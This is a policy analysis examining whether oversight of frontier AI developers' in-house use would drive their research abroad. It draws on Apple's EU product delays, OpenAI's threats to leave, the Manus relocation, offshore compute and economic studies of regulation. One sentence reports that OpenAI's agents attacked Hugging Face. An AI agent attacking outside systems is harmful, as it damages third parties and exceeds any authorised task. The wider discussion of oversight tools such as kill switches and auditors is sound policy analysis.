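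Language was probably one reason Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones late, because the update that brought it there also added French, German, Italian and Spanish. It explains much less about the newer cases. Melamorsicata's *Muse di Meta* (2026) notes that Muse could work in Italian when it launched in the United States on 8 September, yet Meta did not officially offer it in Italy, although Italians could reach it through a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Siri AI began in English only. It now supports French but remains blocked on iPhones in France. It still lacks German, according to *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*, so many Germans would have to wait even if Apple and the Commission settled their dispute.

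Companies may also withhold products to put pressure on regulators. Smartmania's *Na Siri AI si uživatelé v Evropě počkají nekonečně dlouho* reports that the journalist Mark Gurman says Apple is using the absence of Siri AI to turn frustrated customers against the EU's approach. Earlier, when Google's AI Overviews were missing from Europe, the Washington think tank CEPA reported that many European policymakers thought American companies were slowing their launches to make a political point, though the companies said they were being prudent.

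Apple has had a political aim. It asked the EU to repeal the DMA in September 2025, and the Commission said it had "absolutely no intention" of doing so (Fortune, 2025). But Live Translation reached Europe about three months late, after what Apple described as additional engineering work, according to Pixel Envy's *Apple Says AirPods Live Translation Is Coming to the E.U. Next Month*. So at least one of the delays Apple complained about ended with Apple complying while the law stayed in place. Such a delay could come from a real engineering problem, a bargaining tactic or both, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much each contributed.

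The European Parliament has agreed to weaken and delay its AI rules. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* links this to Europe's wish to attract start-ups and get access to models such as Mythos. If that is right, the prospect of missing out on AI can lead lawmakers to weaken a law even when no company moves its research.

### From a missing product to a missing laboratory

Apple did not say in either statement that it was moving a laboratory, team or training run out of Europe. That is weak evidence that nothing moved, because a company explaining a late feature has no reason to discuss where its researchers work. The GovAI study counts releases, and a company could move half its staff abroad without changing that count.

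Moving would not have helped these companies. Apple already develops much of its software in California, and it would face the same conditions on European iPhones even if it had no engineers in Europe. The DMA therefore gave even companies very willing to relocate no reason to do so, though a rule on in-house use could give them one.

Apple's June announcement did affect some development in Europe, but it concerned other companies' apps, not Apple's own research on Siri. Apple said that app developers located in the EU would not be able to test or use the new Siri AI features on iPhones and iPads. If that had continued, a small company in Lyon might have wanted a test team in London or Geneva. By November, Clubic was reporting that European developers could build the integrations but that their EU customers could not use them.

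Withholding a product is also less costly than moving research, and much easier to reverse. Apple can keep selling iPhones in Europe without Siri AI and add it later with a software update. Europe accounted for nearly 27% of Apple's sales in its last financial year, according to PYMNTS, but only the purchases that depend on Siri AI are at risk.

Counting withheld products can make a company look readier to move than it is. Suppose an assistant would earn a company $200 million a year in Europe, but complying with European rules would cost $300 million. The company would withhold the assistant. If a rule on in-house use also cost the company $300 million a year, it would not relocate, because in the earlier relocation example, moving even the restricted experiments paid off only if the rule cost more than about $530 million a year.

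Product launches can also understate the risk that research will move. If the assistant would earn $2 billion a year in Europe and complying would cost $600 million, the company would comply and launch. But a rule on in-house use that cost the same $600 million would lead it to move the restricted experiments. Nearly nine in ten models reached the EU on time, but this should only mildly reassure defenders of oversight, because the companies had European customers to gain by complying.

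A developer subject to a rule on in-house use has no market to withdraw from, so it can only comply, limit the use or move it elsewhere. Limiting the use is the closest equivalent to geofencing. A developer that did this during a waiting period would lose research speed, whereas Apple loses sales but can keep improving Siri in California. European product rules therefore provide little evidence about the competitive-disadvantage objection either.

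The cases suggest that companies pay close attention to what a rule covers. Apple offers an assistant on the Mac but withholds the same assistant from the iPhone. A developer might look for a similarly narrow way to avoid a rule on in-house use. This makes a partial move abroad more plausible than a full one, but we can't tell from these cases how many developers would make one.

Measuring whether regulation drives research abroad would require a group of developers under a costly rule on in-house use, and a record of which ones moved their work. No American or European law now in force imposes such a cost, so no such group exists. Developers would also have to bargain differently from Apple, which can hope that frustrated iPhone owners will complain to Brussels. A developer that objects to oversight of its own research can threaten only to take its jobs and investment elsewhere.

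## Threats to leave and development that moved

AI companies and their supporters have predicted since 2023 that regulation would drive developers away, and enough time has passed to check some of those predictions.

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Sam Altman told an audience at University College London that OpenAI would try to comply, but "if we can't, we'll cease operating", according to ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations*. He then told Reuters that the draft would overregulate AI and that he had heard it would be pulled back. Two days after the London talk, he wrote that the company had "no plans to leave", as DW (2023) reported. Some members of the European Parliament thought he was trying to get the draft pulled back. Kim van Sparrentak, who worked on the law, said they would not be "blackmailed by American companies",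 according to The Decoder (2023).

Altman's threat was conditional, and the condition was never met. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and OpenAI still sells ChatGPT there. Less than four months after the threat, OpenAI announced an office in Dublin, its first in the EU. The threat was also about leaving a market, which OpenAI could have done in 2023 without moving any researchers, so the episode resembles the withheld products more than it supports the offshoring objection.

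### The California warnings

In August 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Scott Wiener that California's SB 1047, the stricter bill that preceded SB 53, would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". It also endorsed a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren that companies might incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California. Incorporating elsewhere would not have helped companies much. According to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, Wiener replied that the bill covered every company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters.

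Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody can check what it would have done, but SB 53 provides a partial test. A news search on 4 December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, found no frontier developer that had moved research, staff or headquarters because of it. The search did not cover moves made because of European rules or New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. One search could easily miss a small team that moved quietly, but it would be much less likely to miss a frontier developer closing its San Francisco headquarters over a safety law.

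In August 2025, OpenAI urged California Governor Gavin Newsom to avoid duplicating federal safety work. A year later, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). OpenAI would be unlikely to ask for stricter rules if it expected them to drive out its engineers, although it might do so to influence changes it thought were coming anyway.

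The lack of departures is weaker evidence about how companies would respond to stricter rules, because their warnings can get proposed laws blocked or weakened. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because of the tech industry's objections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The legislature then weakened SB 53 after more industry lobbying, as Winshell (2025) describes in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Developers therefore stayed under a law they had helped make tolerable, and their earlier prediction about a stricter one could still have been right.

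California may yet provide a better test. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory outside verification, embedded auditors and kill switches. A kill switch that an official could operate would be a form of blocking power. The order is also some evidence that light rules become stricter, since Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier.

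Companies can also fight a state law in court without leaving the state. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged a California law, and Transformer says the case could kill all AI transparency laws.

### OpenAI's talk of leaving California

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*, they did so because of the state's review of OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, and $19 billion of funding depended on the outcome. That is 380 times the earlier estimate of compliance costs for a large developer, $50 million a year. Even if the report was accurate, it shows only that OpenAI might consider leaving over a very large sum.

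OpenAI denied planning to leave. Bisnow, a property news site, pointed out that the company had leased about 800,000 square feet of offices in San Francisco. The following month California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had been investigating the restructuring, said he would not oppose it in court. He told Fortune (2025) he had secured a commitment that OpenAI would "remain right here in California".

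In the memorandum published by the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI says it will keep its headquarters in the state, subject to its boards' legal duties and to the nonprofit's ability to pursue its mission. It must give 21 days' notice before moving a headquarters out. The commitment doesn't cover laboratories or computing, so OpenAI could run its most sensitive research in Texas or Abu Dhabi without breaking it.

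Some companies have left California. San Francisco News' *Business Moguls, Leaders Relocate Out-Of-State* (2026) attributes the oil company Chevron's 2024 move to Houston to high costs and regulation, and says that Google co-founder Larry Page moved assets out of the state to avoid a proposed wealth tax. But a developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin would still be an American company, subject to any federal law on in-house use, and its move would not change the US lead over China.

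Moving to another state is also much easier than moving abroad, because employees need no visas and the company keeps the same investors and largely the same access to chips. A rule that doesn't push a developer to Texas is very unlikely to push one to Singapore. The quiet year under SB 53 is therefore stronger evidence against moves abroad than against moves between states. Under a federal law, however, moving to another state would not help, so a developer determined to escape the law would have to leave the country.

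### A call to leave the country

In June 2026, after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the political magazine CounterPunch published an article urging Anthropic and other American AI companies to move their legal homes and operations abroad. The article did not name a destination, but called for a country willing to promise non-interference in exchange for investment in infrastructure and a reasonable tax rate.

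Anthropic had a stronger reason to leave then than any safety law has given it, but it stayed, and five months later it listed its shares on the Nasdaq. The directive would also have made leaving difficult, because an order that restricts who may use a model can stop a company from taking the model along. It applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, so if Anthropic had sent Mythos to a laboratory abroad, it would presumably have violated the directive as soon as a local employee logged in.

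### Cases where AI work crossed borders

Some AI companies, mostly Chinese ones, have moved, and others have trained models outside the country where they are based. The table shows what moved in each case.

| Case | What moved or was already abroad | Main rule or incentive | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Headquarters and about 40 staff, from China to Singapore | US limits on investment in Chinese AI | China ordered Meta to undo its purchase of the company |
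| Newer Chinese start-ups | Founders and company registration; engineers often stay in China | Access to American capital | China restricted foreign funding, technology exports and travel |
| Chinese model developers | Computing, rented in South-East Asia | US export controls on chips | The US tightened its rules on remote access |
| Stability AI | Training of an image generator, outside the UK | Not established | The UK considered relaxing copyright law; the EU tied its rules to sale |

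Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as writing an app or doing market research. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing in 2022. Since January 2025, American rules have banned some US investments in Chinese AI companies and required investors to report others. The US Treasury reportedly reviewed a $75 million investment in Manus led by the Californian firm Benchmark (Malay Mail, 2025). GMT8 Press' *Manus Exits China Market Amid $500 Million Valuation* reports that investors then asked Manus to move its headquarters, but suggests that this was not the only reason for the move. Manus said that chips were not a reason, because it did not build its own large models.

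Manus had about 120 employees in China. It moved just over 40 key technical staff to Singapore and laid off the rest, according to City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore*. It also stopped serving Chinese customers. Meta bought it for about $2 billion in December 2025.

In April 2026, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered the parties to undo Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus. Its one-line statement gave no reasons, according to *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026). Meta said the purchase had complied with the law. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *The Manus Decision* (2026), attributes the order to where Manus's engineers had developed the technology and gained their expertise. China's export control list did not specifically cover AI agents or large language models,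 so officials used a security review of foreign investment, which has broader criteria and lets them reverse a completed purchase.

China could enforce the order because Manus and its founders still had ties to the country. It barred the two co-founders from leaving, according to Fortune (2026). At the beginning of June, Meta cut off Manus staff's access to its internal data systems, according to *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (The Business Times, 2026). Manus became independent again on 1 September. By the end of that month it was hiring a team to build products for China, according to *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* in the state newspaper Global Times.

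The Manus case partly supports the offshoring objection. An AI company moved its headquarters and core team within months, and regulation was an important reason. But the rule was American, and Manus moved so that American investors could fund it. An American developer would have the opposite incentive. Manus was also easier to move, because its forty engineers build on other companies' models and can work from any office. A frontier developer has thousands of employees and needs enormous computing clusters.

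The outcome also counts against the idea that a rule stops applying once the work has moved. China was able to exercise power over the company even after it had dissolved its original Chinese entity. Washington could not as easily stop founders from leaving the country, but it would have other leverage over an American developer that moved its research abroad and kept its customers, shareholders and many of its staff in the United States. Morgan Lewis says a government's power over a company that has moved depends on how many such ties remain.

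### Founders who leave before they have built anything

Beijing's intervention did not stop other founders from going to Singapore. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* reports that they have become more discreet. Some set up companies with a mix of Chinese and foreign founders, and others arrive with little more than an idea. One Singapore company that makes software for reading text in images uses contractors in Chengdu for most of its engineering. Its managers think investors would value it at 10 to 15 times as much in the United States as in China.

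In such cases, companies move their registration and their search for investors, but much of the technical work stays where it was. Older Chinese companies have done something similar. For example, the e-commerce company Shein moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2022 but still depends on Chinese suppliers, as the Singapore research institute RSIS (2026) notes.

China has responded with more controls. It has told AI companies to get permission before raising Western money and has banned exports of AI technology, including frontier models and source code, according to Hindustan Times. Since early 2026 it has also restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies. In September it began requiring some executives' spouses and children to get approval before going abroad, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

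These controls can backfire. Several recent arrivals in Singapore told Hindustan Times that the travel limits were a reason not to go home. A founder who expects to lose the freedom to travel once successful has a reason to leave before officials regard the company as important. The American government could face the same problem if it tried to stop developers from moving.

### Renting computing abroad

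Chinese model developers have moved their computing abroad while keeping their staff at home. The US has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, so Chinese companies have rented chips in South-East Asia. Megaspeed, for example, used Singapore as a base to supply computing to companies including Alibaba, according to Hindustan Times. Engineers in Beijing can send their training jobs to a data centre in another country.

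Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, normally puts out a major release about every six months. It expects to need at least 12 months if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that estimate is right, moving its computing abroad has roughly doubled the company's pace.

The Commerce Department restricted chip rentals in Asia in response to this practice. Transformer also describes two bills that Congress was considering in July. One, the Remote Access Security Act, would prevent Chinese companies from using American cloud computing. The other would require advanced chips to verify their location, to make smuggling harder.

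OpenAI and Google have also supplied advanced models to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, as both American companies confirmed in July (Constantin, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, 2026). A restriction based on a customer's location is weak if the customer has an office outside the restricted area.

The Chinese case is the objectors' best evidence that a partial move is practical. An American developer could run restricted experiments in a foreign data centre while its engineers stayed in San Francisco. But the rule Chinese developers were avoiding was much more restrictive than light oversight, because it denied them the chips they most needed. It also depended on where the chips were, which a rule on the company itself would not.

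### Copyright and the location of training

A British lawsuit shows what can happen when a law depends on where computing takes place. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the London company Stability AI in the English High Court over the use of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. British copyright law covers copying in Britain, and Getty dropped its training claim during the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that the training took place there.

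Getty still argued that Stability had broken the law by making the finished model available to British users. In November 2025 the judge rejected this claim too, because the model did not store copies of the photographs. She later allowed Getty to appeal on that point. Getty won only a narrow part of its case, which concerned trade marks.

Stability, which is based in London, thus avoided a ruling under British law on whether its training was legal. The case did not establish that it trained abroad for that reason, and it may have done the training there simply because the chips were there. But the British government thought the law affected such decisions. In its December 2024 consultation on copyright and AI, it said that leading developers trained their models in countries with clearer or more permissive rules, and it proposed a copyright exception partly to attract them. The government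 already favoured this change, so its statement is not independent evidence, but it does show that lawmakers may weaken a rule because they believe work has gone elsewhere.

The EU closed the gap differently. A recital to the AI Act says that anyone selling a general-purpose model in the EU should follow EU copyright rules, wherever the model was trained. A rule that tied in-house conduct to a model's later sale would work the same way.

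### What keeps an American developer in place

Staff are probably the strongest reason for a developer to stay. OpenAI's agreement with California attributes the company's growth largely to being in the state, including its access to talent. OpenAI had reason to flatter the state, but its earlier letter against SB 1047 also described California as home to many of the industry's leading researchers. A developer that moved abroad would have to persuade its staff and their families to move too, while competitors offered them jobs nearby. Employees who are not American have less reason to stay, especially after the June directive cut some of them off from their own company's models.

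Access to capital also gives companies a reason to stay in the US. Chinese founders are trying to reach American investors, and shares in MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two of the best-known Chinese developers, had fallen 91% and 85% from their 2026 peaks by about the end of November. A developer could keep its American investors after moving its research, but they would want to know why it was taking on the extra legal risk.

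Existing data centres can't move, and the largest need hundreds of megawatts of electricity that another country may not have. The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*, an opinion piece in a student newspaper, argues that being unable to move also makes companies vulnerable, because once a company has sunk its money into a state, the state can impose burdens that it couldn't have imposed before. A company that foresees this may build its next data centre somewhere else.

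Government contracts give AI companies little financial reason to stay in the United States. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if the government paid all of that in one year, it would be 0.3% of revenue for a company with $65 billion in annual revenue. The relationship with the government matters more than the money, because a company that left to avoid American oversight would have difficulty winning classified work.

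The US government can also control the chips and models a developer would want to take abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply. The June directive showed how quickly the government could impose a similar restriction on a single company. A developer could train a new model abroad instead of exporting an existing one, but this would take months and might still depend on exported American chips.

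American developers are nevertheless building abroad. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would help develop a data centre in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt. Staff in California can use such a site remotely, so the computing can move even if moving people is difficult. But Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries looking for ways to hurt their rivals may pay increasing attention to data centres.

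Computing is the easiest part of a developer to move, because it can be rented abroad, but a well-written law would cover the company and still apply. To escape such a law, the developer would probably also have to move its leadership, much of its staff and perhaps its sales, which are harder to move.

### Moving without leaving

The objectors' best point is that companies rarely need to leave, because they can keep what they have and put new investment in another country. A developer that starts with all its computing in the United States, doubles its total every year and puts 30% of the new capacity abroad would have eight times as much computing after three years, with 26% of it abroad. A search for departures would miss this shift, because the company would not have closed a data centre, dismissed anyone or announced that it was leaving.

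The ties described above do little to prevent this. Sunk investment keeps old data centres running, but it doesn't affect where companies build the next one. New research teams can start in London or Singapore without anyone in San Francisco having to move. Similarly, some Chinese founders now register their first company in Singapore, and these businesses don't appear as departures because they never existed in China. If regulation has such an effect on American developers, eleven months under SB 53 would be too short a time to see it.

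Growth abroad could also have nothing to do with regulation. Developers would seek electricity, local customers, and money from host governments under any American law. OpenAI announced the Abu Dhabi project four months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the law is unlikely to explain it. Attributing a shift to a rule would require data on how developers divided new computing and research jobs between countries before and after the rule took effect, both for companies it covered and for companies it did not. Developers publish little of this data. A government worried about offshoring could require them to report it confidentially, which would be a very small burden compared with the other duties proposed for in-house use.

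## Statistical studies of regulation and location in other industries

Economists already have such data for other industries. Governments take censuses of factories, commercial databases record who invests in which start-up, and some rules apply on only one side of a border. Researchers can therefore compare regulated companies or places with similar ones that a rule did not cover.

Researchers have studied the US Clean Air Act more than almost any other rule of this kind. Its 1970 amendments led to national limits on several air pollutants. A county that exceeds the limit for a pollutant is in "nonattainment", and factories there that emit the pollutant face stricter rules than similar factories in cleaner counties. These more strictly regulated factories must install state-of-the-art equipment when they make a large investment. Since 1977 they have also had to offset new emissions with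 cuts elsewhere in the county.

### How to separate a rule from a trend

Suppose a dirty county and a clean county each have 100 factory jobs when the rule takes effect. Five years later the dirty county still has 100 and the clean one has 120. Someone who looked only at the dirty county would conclude that the rule cost no jobs. A difference-in-differences estimate instead subtracts the change in the unregulated county from the change in the regulated one:

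(100 − 100) − (120 − 100) = −20 jobs

The clean county provides an estimate of the general trend, which the dirty county would presumably have followed without the rule. With many counties and years, researchers estimate the same quantity by regression:

jobs in county c in year t = β × (regulated × after the rule) + δ(c) + τ(t) + error

Here δ(c) accounts for permanent differences between counties, τ(t) accounts for shocks that hit every county in a given year, and β is the effect of the rule.

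The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. If the dirty county would have gained only five jobs without the rule because its steelworks were already declining, the rule reduced employment there by five jobs, not 20. Researchers look for this problem by checking whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in the years before the rule.

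Even with parallel trends, we cannot tell from the estimate where the missing jobs went, because all three possible effects of the rule in the table produce the same estimate.

| What the rule does | Dirty county afterwards | Clean county afterwards | Estimate | National total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | 120 | 0 | 240 |
| 20 jobs disappear | 100 | 120 | −20 | 220 |
| 20 jobs move abroad | 100 | 120 | −20 | 220 |
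| 10 jobs move to the clean county | 110 | 130 | −20 | 240 |

In the last row, each job that moves counts twice, as a loss in the dirty county and a gain in the clean one, but the country as a whole loses no jobs. The offshoring objection depends on the difference between the second and third rows, which a researcher can't detect with only domestic data.

### Factories and air pollution

The best-known estimate comes from Greenstone's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002), which uses 1.75 million observations of factories from 1967 to 1987. It compares polluting factories in nonattainment counties with polluting factories elsewhere and with non-polluting factories in the same county. The second comparison removes the effect of local recessions. When Pittsburgh's economy shrank in the early 1980s, for example, both polluting and non-polluting factories there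 cut jobs, and a study without that comparison would have wrongly attributed the cuts to the Clean Air Act.

Greenstone estimated that nonattainment counties lost about 592,000 jobs in polluting industries over 15 years, relative to attainment counties. That was 3.4% of manufacturing employment. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 118,000 to 1,065,000 jobs. He also estimated losses of $37 billion in capital and $75 billion in output, but the confidence intervals for both include zero.

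He could not tell whether the lost work went abroad, went to cleaner counties or ended. If all of it went to cleaner counties, the true loss in the dirty ones was half his estimate and the national loss was zero. He doubted that all of it did, because steelworks and paper mills are expensive to move and a county that is clean today may exceed the limits tomorrow. Factories that stayed open throughout also grew more slowly, so the effect was not limited to where companies built new ones.

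Greenstone and others had inferred each county's status before 1978 from its pollution monitors, but *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy* (Cropper, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that the government at that time judged whole regions of neighbouring counties together. Using the official classifications, Cropper and colleagues found no significant effect on jobs between 1969 and 1976. They did find a loss of about 500,000 jobs between 1978 and 1988, after the government had started to judge counties one by one and imposed tougher rules on new factories.

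In 1972 about two-thirds of counties were officially over the limit for particulates, so a company looking for a lightly regulated site had few choices. In 1978 only 433 counties were over it. Targeting fewer counties may therefore have encouraged companies to move, but the rules also became stricter, and the study can't fully separate the two effects. Similarly, a state AI law would leave more unregulated places within the country than a federal law would.

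### Moving production abroad

Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. She compared companies that the Clean Air Act affected heavily with others, controlling for differences between firms and for industry trends. She found that regulation led the heavily affected companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3%.

That percentage applies to the assets companies already owned abroad. A company with $10 billion of assets at home and $2 billion abroad would have added $106 million abroad, or about 1% of its domestic assets. The increase also doesn't show that the company closed anything in the United States. Still, it resembles the gradual shift abroad that objectors fear in AI.

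Trade data offer another way to detect production that has moved. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, Levinson and Taylor (2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries where pollution-control costs rose most. For the 20 hardest-hit industries, an earlier version of the paper attributed to regulation a change in net imports equal to more than half of the growth in trade. The published version instead reports a figure for the average industry, about 10%.

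Levinson and Taylor argue that ordinary comparisons understate the effect of pollution rules on imports. If the dirtiest factories in an industry close, for example, the average cost of controlling pollution falls among those that remain, so a researcher sees low costs alongside rising imports and concludes that the rule was harmless. Their study is weaker evidence about relocation, because imports can rise when Mexican companies expand, even if no American company moves.

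Environmental compliance costs seem to have had less effect on where foreign companies invested in the United States. Keller and Levinson (1999), in *Environmental Compliance Costs and Foreign Direct Investment Inflows to U.S. States*, compared states from 1977 to 1994 and found small deterrent effects in especially polluting industries, but no large or widespread effects.

In climate policy, the same mechanism is called carbon leakage, which occurs when a country restricts emissions and some of them move abroad. Evidence on how environmental rules affect foreign investment is mixed, and many researchers find that on average stricter rules do not raise production costs enough to move much of that investment.

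*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviewed the wider literature and reached a similar conclusion. Environmental rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run and affect where companies build plants, mainly in a small group of industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These effects are small compared with general trends in production. The rules also lead companies to invent cleaner technology, but the benefits do not seem to cover their costs of complying, which counts against the stronger version of the Porter hypothesis.

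### Investment and apps after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, is closer to AI because it regulates software. The EU enacted it in April 2016 and began applying it in May 2018. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals for European technology companies with deals in the United States and the rest of the world. After May 2018, European companies got fewer deals and raised less money. The declines were largest for new companies, companies that depended on data and companies that sold to consumers.

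DCI, which argued against such regulation, publicised estimates of 26.1% fewer deals a month and 33.8% less money per deal. Jia and colleagues acknowledged funding from Data Catalyst in the 2018 version of their paper. The published version covers only the short run. Its comparison group is imperfect because the GDPR also applies to many American companies with European users. If the GDPR hurt those companies too, the study understates its effect. If investors moved money from Europe to America, the study counts that money twice, as a European loss and an American gain, just as jobs that moved to the clean county were counted twice.

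*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (2025), a follow-up by Jin, Leccese and colleagues, partly shows where the money went by separating investors by location. According to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), American investors went from around 80 European deals a month to about 50, while their American deals rose from 200 a month in 2014 to about 350 after the law took effect. This looks like relocation, although the rise in American deals may have had nothing to do with European privacy law. European investors, however, made fewer deals in both places, so much of the money they stopped investing in Europe apparently did not go to the United States.

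American investors also led fewer of the European funding rounds. A lead investor usually evaluates the company and organises the other investors, so a start-up that loses one may lose expertise as well as money.

A study of mobile apps reported even larger effects but is much less convincing. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They conclude that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps to exit and cut the number of new ones by about half. Using a model of the app market, they estimate that the law reduced the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

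In a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), Kollnig and Binns objected that the study had no control group and omitted an important variable, so it probably overestimated the number of exits. Without a control group, there is no way to tell whether apps disappeared because of the GDPR or because of something else that happened in 2018. Even if the GDPR caused every exit, the exits would not be evidence of relocation, because deleting an app does not move it elsewhere.

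### Rules and incentives that affect research

Factories and apps are products or make them. The objections to regulating in-house use concern research, on which there are fewer studies.

French labour regulations become much heavier once a company has 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) found that companies just below this threshold are less likely to innovate. When demand for their products rises, they also respond with less innovation than other companies do. The apparent reason is that success would push them over the threshold.

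Aghion and colleagues fitted a model to the data and estimated that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by about 5.4%. About four-fifths of the resulting welfare loss comes from companies innovating less, and the rest comes from having fewer companies or more small ones. The 5.4% is less certain than the pattern at the threshold, because it depends on the model. The rules reduce only incremental innovation, because a company with a radical idea expects to grow far beyond 50 employees and has little reason to worry about them.

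Frontier developers have far more than 50 employees, but one could respond similarly to a capability threshold. For example, it might avoid Amodei's waiting period by making several small improvements, none large enough to make a model "significantly" more capable. Its research would look more incremental in the data, but its location would not change.

Financial incentives can also move research. *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (Wilson, 2009) studied American states that gave companies tax credits for research between 1981 and 2004. In the long run, a 1% fall in the cost of research in a state increased research there by about 2.5%. Nearly all of that increase came from other states, so the credits had almost no effect on the national total. This shows that corporate research can be quite mobile within a country.

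Individual researchers also move in response to taxes. Moretti and Wilson (2017), in *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, tracked scientists with unusually many patents as they moved between states. They estimated a long-run migration elasticity of 1.8 for personal income taxes. Roughly, if scientists could keep 1% more of their income by moving to another state, about 1.8% more of them would move there each year. The elasticity for corporate income taxes was similar, at 1.9.

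This elasticity applies to the number of scientists who move, so even a large one can mean few extra departures. If 100 of California's 10,000 star scientists normally moved to Texas each year, a 5% increase in the income they could keep there would raise the number to 109. The extra nine would be less than 0.1% of California's star scientists, although the losses would add up over time.

Some states calculate a company's corporate tax only from its sales in the state, so the location of its staff barely affects the bill. Moretti and Wilson found that corporate tax in those states had no effect on where scientists worked. The equivalent for in-house AI use would be a law that covers a company wherever it works, although that would be harder to enforce than a tax based on sales, which a state can calculate from ordinary accounts.

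### Studies of AI rules

There is much less research on AI regulation. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) examined the GDPR, the EU's environmental programme and the AI Act. It found no sign that the rules had suppressed innovation, and estimated that differences in strictness explain about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States. The result is evidence against the idea that regulation explains most of Europe's weakness in technology. But it is weak evidence about the effects of a strictly enforced AI law, because the paper appeared in July 2026, a month before the European Commission could begin enforcing the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models.

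A simple comparison of Europe and the United States would also fail the parallel-trends test. AI accounts for nearly half of the world's venture capital, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), and investors in the two regions had put very different amounts into AI before the EU's AI Act applied. A study that ignored this difference would attribute the American boom to the absence of such a law.

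A student thesis by Ion (2025) compares AI adoption by businesses in France, which the AI Act covers, and Britain, which it doesn't. It reports that adoption was 35 percentage points lower under the Act. But it uses only one year of data, which is too little to check whether adoption in the two countries was following the same trend beforehand.

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) looks for the Act's effects on individual developers by examining references to the law on Hugging Face. It records what developers write in their documentation, what users complain about and what changes people say they made because of the Act. According to the paper, little is known about how this community is responding in practice. A company that kept its research private or moved it would not appear in such data.

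None of these studies concerns in-house use, so for now the other industries have to serve as a guide.

### What predicts movement, and where frontier AI fits

Ederington, Levinson and Minier find that, for most industries, pollution control is a small part of total costs and has no relation to trade flows. Greenstone cites a survey in which American manufacturers spent almost $30 billion a year on environmental compliance. That is about 1.5% of the roughly $2 trillion a year they shipped in the period he studied, though the years don't match exactly. The most polluting industries paid a larger share.

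Compliance was estimated earlier to cost a developer with $65 billion in revenue 0.08% of that revenue, or 0.46% with heavy auditing. Light oversight would therefore cost the largest developers well below the level at which economists have found much movement of industry. That conclusion is less certain for a developer with $500 million in revenue, for which the estimate was 2%.

Comparing a waiting period with these costs requires a dollar value for a lost day of research. One possible value is $49 million, the amount Anthropic spent per day on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that rate, losing 25 days a year would cost $1.2 billion, or 1.9% of $65 billion, and losing 75 days would cost $3.7 billion, or 5.7%. This estimate is crude because much of that computing serves customers and would continue during a wait. But the estimated losses are in the range where some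 manufacturers shifted production, and above the $530 million a year at which a partial move paid off in the earlier example. Moving research abroad would save the developer this money only if the rule no longer applied there.

Ederington, Levinson and Minier also find that the industries with the highest pollution costs tend to be the hardest to move, which may explain why so many studies find small effects. Among polluting industries that could move easily, which they call "footloose", costs did have a significant effect on imports.

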